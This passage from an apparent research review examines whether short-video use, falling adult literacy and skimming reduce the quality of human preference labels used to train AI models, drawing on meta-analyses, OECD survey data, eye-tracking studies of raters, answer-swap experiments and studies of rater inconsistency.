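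In a meta-analysis of 71 studies and 98,299 people, those who were more engaged with short videos tended to have poorer attention (a correlation of −0.38) and poorer inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse (−0.41). If engagement and attention both follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.38 means that about 62% of people with above-average engagement have below-average attention, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

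News coverage and social media posts often attached the figure of 98,299 people to the finding about attention. Brown (2025), in *Study*, an article for the magazine Reason, pointed out that most of the studies were about mental health. Only 14 dealt with cognition, and all 14 took place in China. Almost all of them also focused on compulsive viewing. The correlation with poorer cognition depends heavily on what researchers measured:

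- time spent watching: −0.20
- addiction, meaning habitual and uncontrolled use: −0.37
- intensity, meaning emotional attachment to the apps: −0.55

Brown argues that if watching videos gradually weakened people's minds, the time spent watching should matter most. Instead, the strongest results are for people who feel attached to the apps or unable to stop, and people with poor self-control would be expected to have trouble putting their phones down anyway.

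The second point is strong because some of these studies may come close to measuring the same thing twice. In *An 8-week 24-form Tai Chi intervention on cognition in Chinese college students*, Li, Xiao and Cai (2025) used an addiction questionnaire that covers failed attempts to cut down, so someone who scores high on it has already reported a failure of inhibitory control. *Exercise-based interventions for problematic short-video use*, a review of a neighboring field, adds that researchers use "addiction", "dependence" and "overuse" without clearly distinguishing them, and that collecting all the answers in one questionnaire can inflate the correlations between them.

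Brown's argument about viewing time is weaker. People are bad at estimating how long they spend on their phones, and such errors pull correlations toward zero. If reported time has a correlation of 0.6 with actual time, a true correlation of −0.33 between actual time and cognition would show up as about −0.20. The low correlation for time is still not zero, and it could partly reflect poor measurement.

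Nguyen and colleagues don't appear to have replied to Brown, but they had already acknowledged limitations in their paper. They ask readers to interpret the findings cautiously because most of the studies measured everything at a single point in time. About half the studies controlled for personal characteristics such as age and gender, and only about 10% controlled for other social media use. A correlation with short videos may therefore reflect social media use in general.

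Newer work has the same problems. Of the 42 studies that Ebster and colleagues reviewed, 88% took measurements only once, and none used phone logs or other objective records of viewing. One study counted more than two hours a day as excessive, while another used a threshold of seven. Ebster and colleagues report that heavy use is consistently associated with inattention, but they rate the certainty of the evidence as low for 12 studies and very low for the other 30.

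In *Association of Short-Form Video Use With Attention Control and Sleep Quality*, Mohammed, Allampally and colleagues (2026) surveyed 342 medical students in India. Students who opened short-video apps more often rated their own attention control lower, but viewing time had no significant association with these ratings.

This is weak evidence because the numbers are small. The researchers sorted students into low, moderate and high attention control, and 313 of the 342 had moderate control, so the result depends on the remaining 29. Ten of the 17 students with low control opened the apps more than 20 times a day, compared with one of the 12 with high control. Poor attention control may also cause the frequent use, since someone who is easily distracted will keep reaching for the phone.

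### Tests instead of questionnaires

Studies that test people directly have more mixed results. Li and colleagues screened about 1,800 students at a Chinese college for problematic video use and compared some of the highest scorers with some of the lowest. On two tests, the heavy users were as accurate as the light users but slower. In one, they had to press a key for one letter but not for another, and took about 500 to 530 milliseconds, compared with about 420 for the light users. In the other, they judged whether the meaning of a color word matched the color of its letters. The two groups did about equally well on a number cancellation test, which resembles the d2.

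To test whether Tai Chi would help, Li and colleagues assigned half the heavy users to eight weeks of classes and asked the rest to carry on as usual. Two months after the classes ended, no significant differences remained between any of the groups. On the first test, the heavy users who had taken no classes had sped up to about 478 milliseconds, and the light users had slowed to 473.

The researchers stress that the benefits of Tai Chi faded. The untreated heavy users matter more to the question of media harm, because they caught up even though they were supposed to maintain their viewing habits. Practice may have helped them, and some of the original gap may have been chance, which is likely with about 30 people per group. Either way, the gap doesn't look like lasting damage.

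Researchers have also found differences in brain recordings. Ebster and colleagues describe an Austrian study in which 29 students had to spot rare shapes among common ones. Students who watched short videos for more than four hours a day had a weaker P300, a brain response about 300 milliseconds after a rare event that researchers use as a sign of attention. The study compared only 14 heavy users with 15 others, grouped by their own estimates of viewing time, so it justifies little beyond running a larger study.

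### Inattention as a cause of heavy viewing

All these comparisons could come out the same way if poor attention leads people to watch more videos. Suppose that 100 people are distractible and 100 are not, and that watching videos has no effect on attention. The distractible people find it harder to stop watching, so 60 of them become heavy viewers, compared with 30 of the others. A survey would then find that 67% of heavy viewers are distractible, compared with 36% of light viewers, which would make it look as if videos nearly doubled the risk.

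Researchers on both sides take seriously the possibility that people who already have attention problems or anxiety turn to apps like TikTok and Instagram Reels for distraction or to cope. Dolan (2025), in *Large meta-analysis links TikTok and Instagram Reels to poorer cognitive and mental health*, reports that Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this. The studies they reviewed can't show how often this happens or how often the videos cause the problems.

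Both could happen at once. A distractible person might watch more, become a little more distractible, and then watch more again. A third factor, such as poor sleep, could also contribute. In the survey by Mohammed and colleagues, students who watched for longer slept worse, and a tired person may both concentrate badly and lack the will to stop scrolling. If videos cause the lost sleep, they indirectly cause the poor attention, but a few good nights' sleep might fix it.

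Researchers can separate these explanations by following the same people over time to see whether the viewing or the inattention comes first. Two of the 42 studies in the review by Ebster and colleagues were longitudinal. Even this method can give the wrong answer if something else, such as a stressful year at school, affects both.

### Changing what people watch

Researchers can avoid the problem with experiments that randomly assign what each person watches. Several such experiments have tested prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later, such as taking a pill after dinner.

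In an experiment described in *Attention Spans Aren't Shrinking*, people had to press one key for real words and another for made-up ones. About one trial in ten showed the name of a color, which called for a different key. Partway through the task, they took a ten-minute break. According to *The Influence of Short-Video Usage on Prospective Memory* (Zhai, Guo and Wang, 2026), those who spent the break on TikTok got worse at remembering what to do when a color word appeared, while those who rested, used Twitter or watched YouTube did not. A follow-up experiment varied how freely people could switch between videos, and only those with unlimited switching got worse.

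The harm seems to come from jumping quickly between unrelated videos rather than from ranking them for engagement. Twitter also ranks posts to hold people's attention, yet ten minutes of using it did no measurable harm. The videos would presumably do the same harm if they came in random order.

Zhai and colleagues ran two more experiments with Chinese college students. In the first, 106 students watched either short videos from their usual app or longer videos for 40 minutes. They then judged the colors of words and had to press the space bar whenever a special cue appeared, which happened four times. On average, the short-video group responded correctly to 47% of the cues (just under two) and the long-video group to 62% (about two and a half). The groups did equally well on the main color task.

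The theory behind the experiment is that attention lingers on the videos after they end. It predicts harm mainly when the cues are hard to notice, but the effect was about the same for easy and hard cues. In the second experiment, 64 students had only one cue word to remember, and the difference between the groups (51% against 60%) was not statistically significant. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a simpler task protects people from the effect. But with so few students, the data are also compatible with a gap as large as the one in the first experiment. The researchers had not registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to judge how much weight to give one positive result and one null result.

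If the effect is real, it could easily show up in rating work. Rating instructions often include rules that apply only occasionally, such as flagging any answer that gives dangerous medical advice. A rater who scrolls through videos during a break might come back and choose between answers as well as before but forget the rule, and a company that checks only the choices wouldn't notice. *Attention Spans Aren't Shrinking* also mentions an experiment in which people who had just watched TikTok paid less attention to a news article, a task closer to what raters do.

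These experiments test people within minutes of watching, so they don't show lasting harm. Any demanding interruption might have a similar short-term effect. Measuring long-term effects requires longer experiments. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues that included both a survey and a longer-term experiment. People who watched more short videos had poorer sustained attention in the survey, but watching short videos produced no significant change in the experiment. This would be expected if people with poorer attention choose to watch more short videos, although an experiment can also miss an effect that takes years to build up.

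### Taking the internet off people's phones

The best evidence that phones affect attention comes from *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being* (2025), a month-long trial of 467 people by Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues. An app blocked all internet access on participants' phones for two weeks, but they could still call, text and go online on a computer. One group had the block in the first half of the month and the other in the second, so each could serve as a comparison for the other.

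After two weeks without mobile internet, people did better on a computer test of sustained attention. This is stronger evidence than any of the surveys because people were randomly assigned to give up mobile internet first or later, and the test didn't rely on self-reports.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. The block removed short videos and social media, but also email, maps, news and games. People knew when it was on and may have expected to feel sharper. Castelo and colleagues found that people spent more time meeting others in person, exercising and being in nature, and that these changes explained part of the benefits. Someone who replaced TikTok with television might not benefit.

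The trial also suggests that any effect phones have on attention can be reversed quickly, at least in part. That fits poorly with McNeill's comparison to a polluted lake, which stays murky long after fertilizer stops flowing into it, and better with Mark's idea of a habit.

If constant mobile internet lowers sustained attention, though, it's puzzling that d2 scores didn't fall as smartphones spread. Andrzejewski and colleagues looked for a point where the trend changed direction and found none. The effect may be too small to see among such varied groups, or better education may have hidden it. People may also concentrate well on a ten-minute test with their phones put away but less well at home with a phone beside them, and many crowdworkers do their rating in those conditions.

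## Whether adults read less and less closely

Someone who can concentrate may still read badly. To compare two answers, a rater has to understand several hundred words on a screen, notice where the answers differ and decide which differences matter. If adults have become worse at this, their feedback could suffer even though concentration tests show no clear decline.

### The Survey of Adult Skills

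The best evidence comes from the Survey of Adult Skills, a test of reading, arithmetic and problem solving run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD gave the test to about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and regions and published the results in December 2024 (OECD, 2024). Twenty-seven of these countries and regions had also taken part in an earlier round, most of them in 2011–12. The OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* reports that literacy scores fell significantly in 11 of the 27, did not change significantly in 14, and rose only in Finland (by 15 points) and Denmark (by 9).

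The significant falls in Schleicher and Scarpetta's *Survey of Adult Skills 2023 Insights and Interpretations* (2024) were 31 points in Poland, 28 in Lithuania, 23 in South Korea, 21 in New Zealand, 20 in Slovakia, 15 in Hungary, 12 in Austria and the United States, 10 in Israel, 9 in Czechia and 7 in France. Schleicher and Scarpetta advise caution about Poland, where many people gave unusual patterns of answers. The scale has 500 points, and most of its levels are 50 points wide, so the American fall is about a quarter of a level.

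Adults at Level 1 can understand short texts and organized lists when the information is clearly marked. Those below Level 1 can understand short, simple sentences at most. On average across the participating OECD countries, 26% of adults are at Level 1 or below. The Institute of Education Sciences, part of the US education department, reports that the share in the United States rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. The average American is at Level 2. According to Education Week (2024), someone at that level can find out from a website how to order a recycling cart, but would struggle to look up a book's author in a library's online catalog.

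Choosing between two burger recipes probably takes Level 2 literacy, which includes combining information from more than one source. Finding a subtle mistake in a long medical answer is more like Level 3, which includes interpreting and evaluating complex texts. Only 42% of adults aged 25 to 64 reach Level 3 or above, according to the OECD's *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults*. A randomly chosen adult would therefore be an unreliable judge of difficult comparisons even if scores had never fallen.

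### Why the scores fell

Older people and immigrants score lower on average, and both groups have grown in many countries. The OECD therefore recalculated the new scores as if each population still had its earlier mix of ages, sexes and immigrant backgrounds. Austria's fall shrank from 11.9 points to 5.6 and France's from 6.7 to 5, and neither remained significant. Scores in Norway and Sweden would have risen. In most countries, though, the adjustment made only a modest difference. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* finds that population change explains almost none of the increase in adults with weak reading or arithmetic in Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia. Immigration is also unlikely to be the main cause in the United States. About a third of American adults with low literacy were born abroad, and that share has stayed stable (University of Hamburg, 2025).

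Average scores fell by 19 points among people who hadn't finished upper secondary school, 12 among those who had, and 9 among those with a degree or similar qualification. Some of this decline could happen without anyone reading worse, if people who once wouldn't have gone to university now do. Suppose that 50 people with degrees average 290 points and 50 without average 250. If ten people in the second group who each score 270 get degrees, the average falls to about 287 among graduates and 245 among the rest, even though all 100 people read as well as before. This can't explain the whole decline, because the average for all adults aged 25 to 64 also fell by 9 points.

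The test also changed. About a quarter of people took the first round on paper, while everyone in the second used a tablet. The new version has more digital texts and more tasks that involve several sources, and only about a third of its questions came from the old one. The OECD's trials supported comparing the two versions, and the OECD allows for the extra uncertainty in its calculations. Because of that uncertainty alone, a country's score has to move by more than 6 points for the change to count as significant, so France's change only just qualifies.

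Schleicher and Scarpetta suggest that changed reading habits and more exposure to digital and social media "might have an impact", but they also suggest other possible causes, including jobs that give people less practice. The survey gives some reasons to doubt that media habits are to blame. Internet use rose from 76% to 93% of adults across the OECD between 2012 and 2023, but Finland and Denmark still improved. Scores also fell in more countries among people aged 55 to 65 (12, with rises in four) than among those aged 16 to 24 (eight, with rises in three), whereas one might expect the young to do worst if short videos were the main cause. However, more schooling could be hiding some harm to the young.

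Arithmetic scores held up better than reading scores, with significant gains in eight places and losses in seven. Arithmetic tests also take concentration, so a general loss of attention should have lowered both scores. A fall in reading alone fits better with people practicing reading less.

The American reading score in 2023 was 12 points below both the 2012–14 and 2017 scores, so practically all of the fall came after 2017. TikTok spread in those years, but the pandemic also happened and the OECD changed its test. By then, the office workers Gloria Mark studied were no longer switching screens at an increasing rate, so whatever shortened their time on each screen doesn't seem to have lowered Americans' reading scores at the same time.

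### Reading for pleasure

Americans seem to be getting less practice at reading. *The decline in reading for pleasure over 20 years* (Bone, Bu and colleagues, 2025) uses a government survey in which 236,270 people aged 15 and over recalled everything they did in one 24-hour period. The data cover 2003 to 2023, except for 2020, when the pandemic interrupted the interviews. The share who read for pleasure that day peaked at 28% in 2004 and fell to 16% in 2023, or by about 3% a year.

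People who did read spent longer on it, averaging 97 minutes in 2023 compared with 83 in 2003. The average for the whole population dropped from 23 minutes in 2004 to 16 in 2023 only because fewer people read at all. The longer times are weak evidence that feeds haven't made it hard for readers to stay with a book, because the people who gave up reading may have been those who used to read for ten minutes before bed. Losing them would raise the average for everyone left.

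Some of the apparent decline may come from what the survey counts as reading. Its examples include magazines, e-readers and audiobooks, but not phones, tablets or computers, so someone who switched from a newspaper to a news site may appear to have stopped reading. Until 2006 the survey also counted reading scripture, which it then reclassified as a religious activity. Bone and colleagues expect these problems to have had little effect, partly because most people who read on devices also read print.

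Other surveys differ on the trend. In one series, the share of American adults who had read a book for pleasure in the past year fell from 61% in 1992 to 49% in 2022. In a Pew Research Center series, the share who had read any book in the past year stayed at about 75% from 2011 to 2021. But asking whether someone has read a book in the past year can miss a large change, since a person who goes from a book a week to a book a year gives the same answer.

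Bone and colleagues discuss the idea that digital media have taken time from reading but didn't test it. They also cite evidence that reading for pleasure has been falling since the 1940s, long before feeds existed. In their own data, the decline was steeper among people over 65 than among younger people, even though older people aren't the main audience for short videos. Feeds may well have continued a shift that television began, but these data can't show how much feeds added.

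Even a large fall in leisure reading is weak evidence of how people read when they are paid to. A contractor who hasn't opened a novel in years may read contracts or code all day. The decline matters for feedback mainly if lack of practice makes people worse readers.

### Paper and screens

Raters almost always read on screens, and many studies have compared how well people understand text on screens and on paper. In *Don't throw away your printed books*, Delgado, Vargas and colleagues combined 54 studies from 2000 to 2017 with 171,055 participants. They included only studies that used comparable texts in both forms, without links or other extras. People who read on paper scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of people reading on paper do better than the average person reading on a screen.

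The gap was larger when readers had limited time. Delgado and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Ackerman and Lauterman, in which people who read on a computer under time pressure scored lower than paper readers and were more overconfident about how much they understood. When people could take as long as they wanted, they scored as well on a computer as on paper. This could matter a lot for raters, who often have a financial reason to hurry and may not realize what they have missed.

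Delgado and colleagues also used the studies' dates to test two explanations, and found that the gap between paper and screens had grown over time. Growth is what we would expect if technology encourages a fast, shallow style of reading. If people did badly on screens because they weren't used to them, the gap should have shrunk as screens became familiar. This is the strongest support that research on screens offers for the claim about media habits. But the later studies may have used different devices or harder tasks, and the analysis doesn't separate the effects of feeds from those of email or online textbooks. A growing gap also doesn't show that screen reading got worse in absolute terms.

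A newer analysis suggests that scrolling causes much of the gap. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger (2026), in *Decoding digital reading*, combined 56 studies to compare paper with computers, tablets, e-readers and smartphones. When readers had to scroll, paper was better by 0.35 to 0.48 standard deviations, depending on the device. When they didn't, the difference was only 0.03 to 0.12, too small to be reliable. The question isn't completely settled, because Delgado and colleagues also recorded whether readers had to scroll and didn't find that it mattered.

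Two answers of about 140 words each fit side by side on a laptop, but a rater comparing two long reports has to scroll between them and may lose track of where they differ. If scrolling is the problem, developers can improve the layout, which would help raters whatever their media habits.

### Reading online for fun

People who read more posts and articles in their leisure time understand texts only very slightly better on average, which is weak evidence that such reading keeps them in practice. *Do New Forms of Reading Pay Off?* (Altamura, Vargas and Salmerón, 2023) combined studies from 2000 to 2022 with 469,564 participants and found an average correlation of 0.055 between leisure digital reading and comprehension, according to Education Research Report's *The Relationship Between Leisure Digital Reading Habits and Text Comprehension* (2025). At that correlation, about 52% of people who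 read more than average online would have above-average comprehension, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Earlier research had found a medium-sized correlation for reading in print.

The correlation between online reading and comprehension is slightly positive, so people who read more online don't understand less. But it suggests that online reading is a poor substitute for print as practice, and that someone who replaces print with it could slowly fall behind. ScienceBlog's *Digital leisure reading does little to improve reading comprehension for students* summarizes the researchers' two explanations: devices distract readers with other things to do, and online texts tend to be short and fast-paced, with simpler vocabulary and lower quality. The second explanation applies to many feeds.

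It's also possible that good readers choose books, since a correlation can't show whether print made them good readers. Altamura told Tech & Learning (*Digital Leisure Reading Does Less to Aid Comprehension Than Print Reading*) that most of the studies covered secondary school or university students. Students are still developing as readers, so the results may not apply to a 39-year-old crowdworker.

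### Whether raters resemble the people whose reading declined

Information about raters comes from a few small groups. The crowdworkers in the study by de Langis and colleagues averaged 39 years of age, and most of WebGPT's contractors had degrees. Of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered a demographic survey, about three quarters were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a degree. The WebGPT and InstructGPT contractors were more educated than the general population and had passed a screening.

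The OECD's figures suggest that literacy has declined less among such people. Among adults with a degree or similar qualification, 60% reach Level 3 in literacy and 13% are at Level 1 or below. Among those who didn't finish upper secondary school, 12% reach Level 3 and 61% are at Level 1 or below. Scores fell most in this second group. In several countries, including the United States, Japan and France, the best readers scored about as well as before while the weakest got worse. In 2023, Americans with postgraduate degrees were also 2.8 times as likely to read for pleasure on a given day as those who had at most finished high school, and this gap had widened over the years.

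National trends may also be the wrong comparison. Many of the InstructGPT contractors came from Southeast Asia, and Singapore was the only country from that region in the OECD's survey. A fall in American scores is very weak evidence about how closely a rater in the Philippines reads answers in a second language.

Even among graduates, however, four in ten don't reach Level 3, and Schleicher and Scarpetta warn that a degree may no longer be as strong a sign of a person's skills as it once was. A company that hires raters by their degrees therefore gets somewhat weaker readers than it did ten years ago with the same requirement, whether graduates read worse because of their phones or because universities now admit more people. A reading test would solve this problem for hired raters, but ordinary users take no test before they vote on an answer, and their reading ability is probably closer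 to the national average.

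## How closely raters read the answers they compare

Reading tests measure how well people can read when asked to try, but raters may read less carefully at work. Researchers have therefore begun to record raters' cursor and eye movements. The first recordings of people comparing chatbot answers date from 2025, and only a few studies exist so far.

### What raters skip

De Langis and colleagues built the largest collection, PreferRead, by having three raters judge each of 1,000 comparisons with the text blurred except around the cursor. On average, raters rested the cursor on 59% of the words in the prompt and 55% of the words in the answers.

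Raters rarely skipped the beginning of an answer, but they skipped more as it went on. They also skipped more of the answer they rejected, about 22 words compared with 16 in the one they chose. (These counts must use a narrower definition of skipping than the 55% figure, since 45% of a typical answer is about 60 words.) De Langis and colleagues think raters often recognize the worse answer early and stop reading it.

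That saves time and is often reasonable, but it makes some mistakes more likely than others. If an answer starts well and gives a dangerous dose in its last sentence, a rater who stops halfway will judge it as if it were good throughout. Xing's model describes this kind of hidden difference.

Raters re-read something in 54% of trials. They returned to the answer they chose in 38% of trials, to the prompt in 26% and to the rejected answer in 25%. When they re-read anything, they looked last at their chosen answer 74% of the time. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final check before submitting. If so, raters more often check that their favorite is good than that the other answer is bad. Another possible explanation is that raters lean toward whichever answer they looked at last.

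### How much skipping is normal

Covering 55% of the words doesn't necessarily mean a rater was careless, because even attentive readers pass quickly over words like "a" and "the". A laboratory study, *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), gives a rough benchmark. It tracked the eyes of 24 people, all with at least a master's degree, as they judged answers that averaged only 58 words. Participants could turn down prompts they felt unqualified to judge. Even so, their eyes never rested on about half the words.

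Both figures only approximate the share of words people missed, because readers can take in a short word while looking at the one next to it. But the laboratory result makes it hard to blame PreferRead's 55% on hurried or poorly educated crowdworkers.

In a laboratory study by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, participants spent slightly more time per word on rejected answers, while PreferRead's raters skipped more of them. Two differences between the studies could explain this. The laboratory study showed each answer on its own screen, so participants couldn't drop one as soon as the other looked better. It also used "rejected" labels from an existing dataset rather than its participants' own choices. A poor answer may take longer to make sense of when it's the only thing on the screen.

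PreferRead used answers from a 2022 dataset, and chatbots have improved a lot since then. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3. Its 59 crowdworkers picked topics they wanted to learn about and asked their own questions, while a website recorded their mouse movements and used their webcams to estimate where they looked.

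These raters also paid most attention to the early part of an answer, especially a long one. Some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some barely read the answer at all. The original group of 83 workers probably read even less, because Chang and colleagues had already removed 24 of them after checking how much of the text they viewed and how well they summarized the conversation.

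Raters were more likely to prefer an answer if they had read further into it. Chang and colleagues used such reading patterns to predict which of two answers a rater would choose, and their predictions were right 64% of the time. Models given only the text were right about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The 64% is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the most useful reading measures using the same data they tested on. With all the measures included, accuracy was 61%.

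The researchers' explanation is that people finish reading what they like. The recordings fit that explanation, but they also fit another, that people come to like an answer because they have read more of it. If so, a good answer could lose the comparison because of a dull opening.

### Less reading without less agreement

If shallow reading makes labels worse, raters who read less should disagree more. De Langis and colleagues could check this because three people judged every pair.

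Overall agreement between raters was low. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, was 0.25. With two options that raters choose about equally often, this means that two raters picked the same answer about 62.5% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and raters made independent mistakes, each rater would be right about 75% of the time, since 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625.

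Raters who disagreed had read 57% of the words on average, compared with 58% for those who agreed, and the difference was not statistically significant. If skimming had lowered some raters' accuracy from 75% to 60%, two such raters would agree only 52% of the time, so disagreement should have been clearly more common where coverage was low. Raters who disagreed had also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds a word compared with 315. These results count against the idea that labels get noisier as raters read fewer words.

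Other reading habits were associated with agreement. Raters who agreed were more likely to have re-read something, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two answers, which de Langis and colleagues take as a sign of indecision. Re-reading may help people judge better, or conscientious people may just re-read more.

Raters can stop early and still agree when one answer is plainly worse, but when the answers are close, they read slowly and disagree anyway. A mix of easy and hard pairs could therefore make low coverage look harmless even if skimming leads to worse judgments on the hard ones. A fairer test would compare raters who read different amounts of the same pair, or randomly assign how much each rater reads.

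Raters can also agree on the wrong answer. Suppose one answer about a medicine is friendly and clear but gets the dose wrong at the end, while the other is dry and correct. Three raters who stop halfway might all choose the friendly one. If one of them read to the end and chose the other answer, accuracy would rise even though agreement fell. This is plausible because PreferRead's raters tended to skip the same parts.

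PreferRead has no answer key for checking whether its raters chose correctly. Its raters matched the labels in the original dataset 59% of the time, and the researchers who built that dataset had agreed with their own raters 63% of the time. Both figures measure agreement between opinions rather than accuracy. To measure accuracy, researchers could plant known errors at the beginnings and ends of answers and count how often raters miss them.

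### Fifteen minutes of reading for three dollars

A rater reading at 238 words a minute would need about 15 minutes to read their ten PreferRead comparisons once. The $3 fee also covered a tutorial with two examples and two practice items. If the tutorial took five minutes, a rater who read everything once and never paused to think would earn $9 an hour.

The recorded times suggest that most raters did more than glance at the text. They spent about 325 milliseconds a word on the two answers, which together average 272 words. The description of the measure doesn't make clear whether the 325 milliseconds is averaged over every word or only over those on which the cursor rested. If it includes every word, a typical rater spent 88 seconds on the two answers, longer than the 69 seconds needed to read them straight through once. If it includes only the words on which the cursor rested, the total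 is about 49 seconds.

The blurred text makes these times hard to apply to ordinary rating work. In a pilot survey, seven of 68 participants complained that uncovering words with the mouse slowed them down, and the extra effort may have made some people skip more than usual. Others may have read more than usual, because the instructions said to read carefully and raters were probably aware that the site was tracking their cursor. Some pilot participants said that the small window helped them concentrate. Ordinary labeling sites show all the text at once, and raters there may read more or less of it.

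### Swapping the chosen answer

Another experiment tested whether raters notice when someone swaps the answer they chose for the one they rejected. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), Wu had 50 crowdworkers make 20 comparisons each. After half of the comparisons, the site showed the chosen answer again and asked why it was better. Four times per person, it secretly showed the other answer instead, under a heading saying the rater had chosen it.

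Raters objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, leaving 91% unreported. Thirty-nine of the 50 raters never objected. One rater had chosen an answer that connected Lucifer's title "morning star" with the planet Venus. The site then showed the other answer, which wrongly said Lucifer is a planet, and the rater praised it as "specific and accurate". Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely giving a made-up explanation for one's own behavior.

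It's tempting to conclude that the raters hadn't read the answers, but their explanations suggest otherwise. Wu had language models compare each explanation with both answers, then checked the results by hand:

| What the rater wrote after a swap | Number | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reported the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
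| Gave reasons too vague to match to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

Raters who described the answer they had chosen while a different one was on the screen must have read at least part of their chosen answer and remembered it. They probably didn't look closely at the page that asked for their reasons. Raters who described the swapped-in answer had read that page but seem to have forgotten or misremembered which answer they picked. Only the vague explanations fit well with hardly reading anything, and a bored rater who had read both answers could also write "Good response."

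Earlier research also shows that this effect doesn't depend on careless reading. In the original 2005 experiment, people chose between photographs of faces, with no text to read, and didn't notice 87% of the swaps at the time.

Some raters may have noticed the swaps and kept quiet. About 40% showed some awareness of them, either during the task or in a questionnaire afterward. Nine people described the swaps at the end though they had never objected to them. A crowdworker who thinks the site has a bug may not think it worth reporting.

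An ordinary labeling site records the rater's first choice and doesn't swap it, so the failures in this experiment came after a normal label would have been recorded. The 91% is therefore not an error rate for preference labels. Wu separately trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels, but the swaps don't show that real labels are as bad as those.

The experiment casts doubt on one common safeguard. Projects such as HelpSteer3-Preference ask raters to explain their choices, partly so that others can see their reasoning. Wu found that explanations after unnoticed swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write. A company that reads only the explanation may be unable to tell a rater's real reasons from ones invented on the spot.

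The raters may also not have cared much which answer they chose. Their choices matched the labels in the original dataset only 56% of the time. A choice between two mediocre answers would be easier to forget than one between a good answer and a terrible one.

### When the same rater gives different scores

Another way to check labels is to see whether raters agree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with two datasets. The first, PRISM, contains people's ratings of chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. The researchers found 44 cases in which the same person rated an identical exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart.

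One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The reply was "Hi there! How can I help you today?", which is too short for careless reading to explain the different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the 44 cases to people having no real opinion, and 14 to people forming opinions on the spot that could easily have been different.

The researchers attribute only four cases to confusion about the task or a failure to read. In one, a rater gave scores of 91 and 50 to a chatbot that had only repeated the user's words. However, the researchers inferred these causes from the content and the scores, and did not observe anyone reading. A rater who drags a slider to a random position would look the same in the scores as one with no opinion.

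It's hard to say how common such conflicts are in PRISM. The paper's main analysis finds conflicting scores in 20% of very similar pairs, while an appendix using a much larger pool of pairs reports about 55%.

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 American crowdworkers rated how harmful it would be for an AI to help with each of 150 requests. The raters had passed a literacy test and three attention checks, and they earned $15 an hour. Most requests were only a sentence or two long.

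Even these raters were sometimes inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues chose three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words, and about 17% of the time a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Fatigue, unlike text length, could explain this, since raters judged all 150 requests in one session after answering 60 survey questions.

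Ghafouri and colleagues report that dropping inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms. They repeatedly drew five raters at random and took a majority vote, counting any score above 50 as "harmful".

Their appendix suggests a smaller effect. Compared with a vote among all raters, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests (about 11%) when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. Together these make 28, or 18.7%, which may be where the larger figure comes from. Li and colleagues had also deliberately filled the dataset with borderline requests, on which a small change in who votes can easily change the result.

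A more serious problem with using this result as evidence about careful reading is how Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency. They compared how much a rater's scores varied within one topic with how much they varied across random sets of requests. A rater who gave 90 to every request about weapons and 10 to every request about money would look perfectly consistent, because their scores wouldn't vary within either topic. A rater who gave 20 to the mild requests and 90 to the dangerous ones in both topics would look much less consistent.

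The second rater must have read the requests, while the first could have scored them by spotting a single word. Dropping "inconsistent" raters could therefore remove some of the careful ones. The measure might still identify people with unstable opinions, but not those who were paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

### No earlier recordings to compare

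None of these studies can show that raters read less closely than they used to. Each team recorded one group of people over a short period, and nobody ran the same task ten or twenty years ago. Raters in PreferRead covered 55% of the words, but raters in 2010 might have covered 80%, or the same 55%. Attention checks have been used for longer, so they are a better place to look for a trend.

None of these studies measured how much time raters spend on feeds or short videos. Li and colleagues did ask how often people use social media, and found that frequent users rated requests as somewhat more harmful. But together, all the personal traits they tested explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings.

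Ghafouri and colleagues used the same survey answers to test whether frequent social media users are less consistent raters, as they should be if social media use made people judge less carefully. They found no sign that they are. The estimated effect was −0.006 (95% confidence interval about −0.04 to 0.03), on a scale where 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a topic as across random requests.

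This is the closest these studies come to directly testing whether media habits affect labels, but the test is weak. It covers 97 people, all of whom had already passed the literacy test and attention checks. It relies on self-reported frequency of social media use, which could include anything from scrolling through videos to messaging relatives. Since the measure of inconsistency may favor people who skim for the topic, frequent users could be reading less carefully without appearing less consistent.

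## Whether crowdworkers have become less attentive

Attention checks, questions with a known right answer, have been common in online surveys for more than fifteen years, and their results are the longest record of how carefully crowdworkers read. Most of that record comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for pay. It covers people answering surveys, not people comparing AI answers, so any conclusion about raters is an inference from a different job. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) plausibly suggest that fatigue and boredom may affect labeling even more than surveys, because labeling is so repetitive.

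### What attention checks catch

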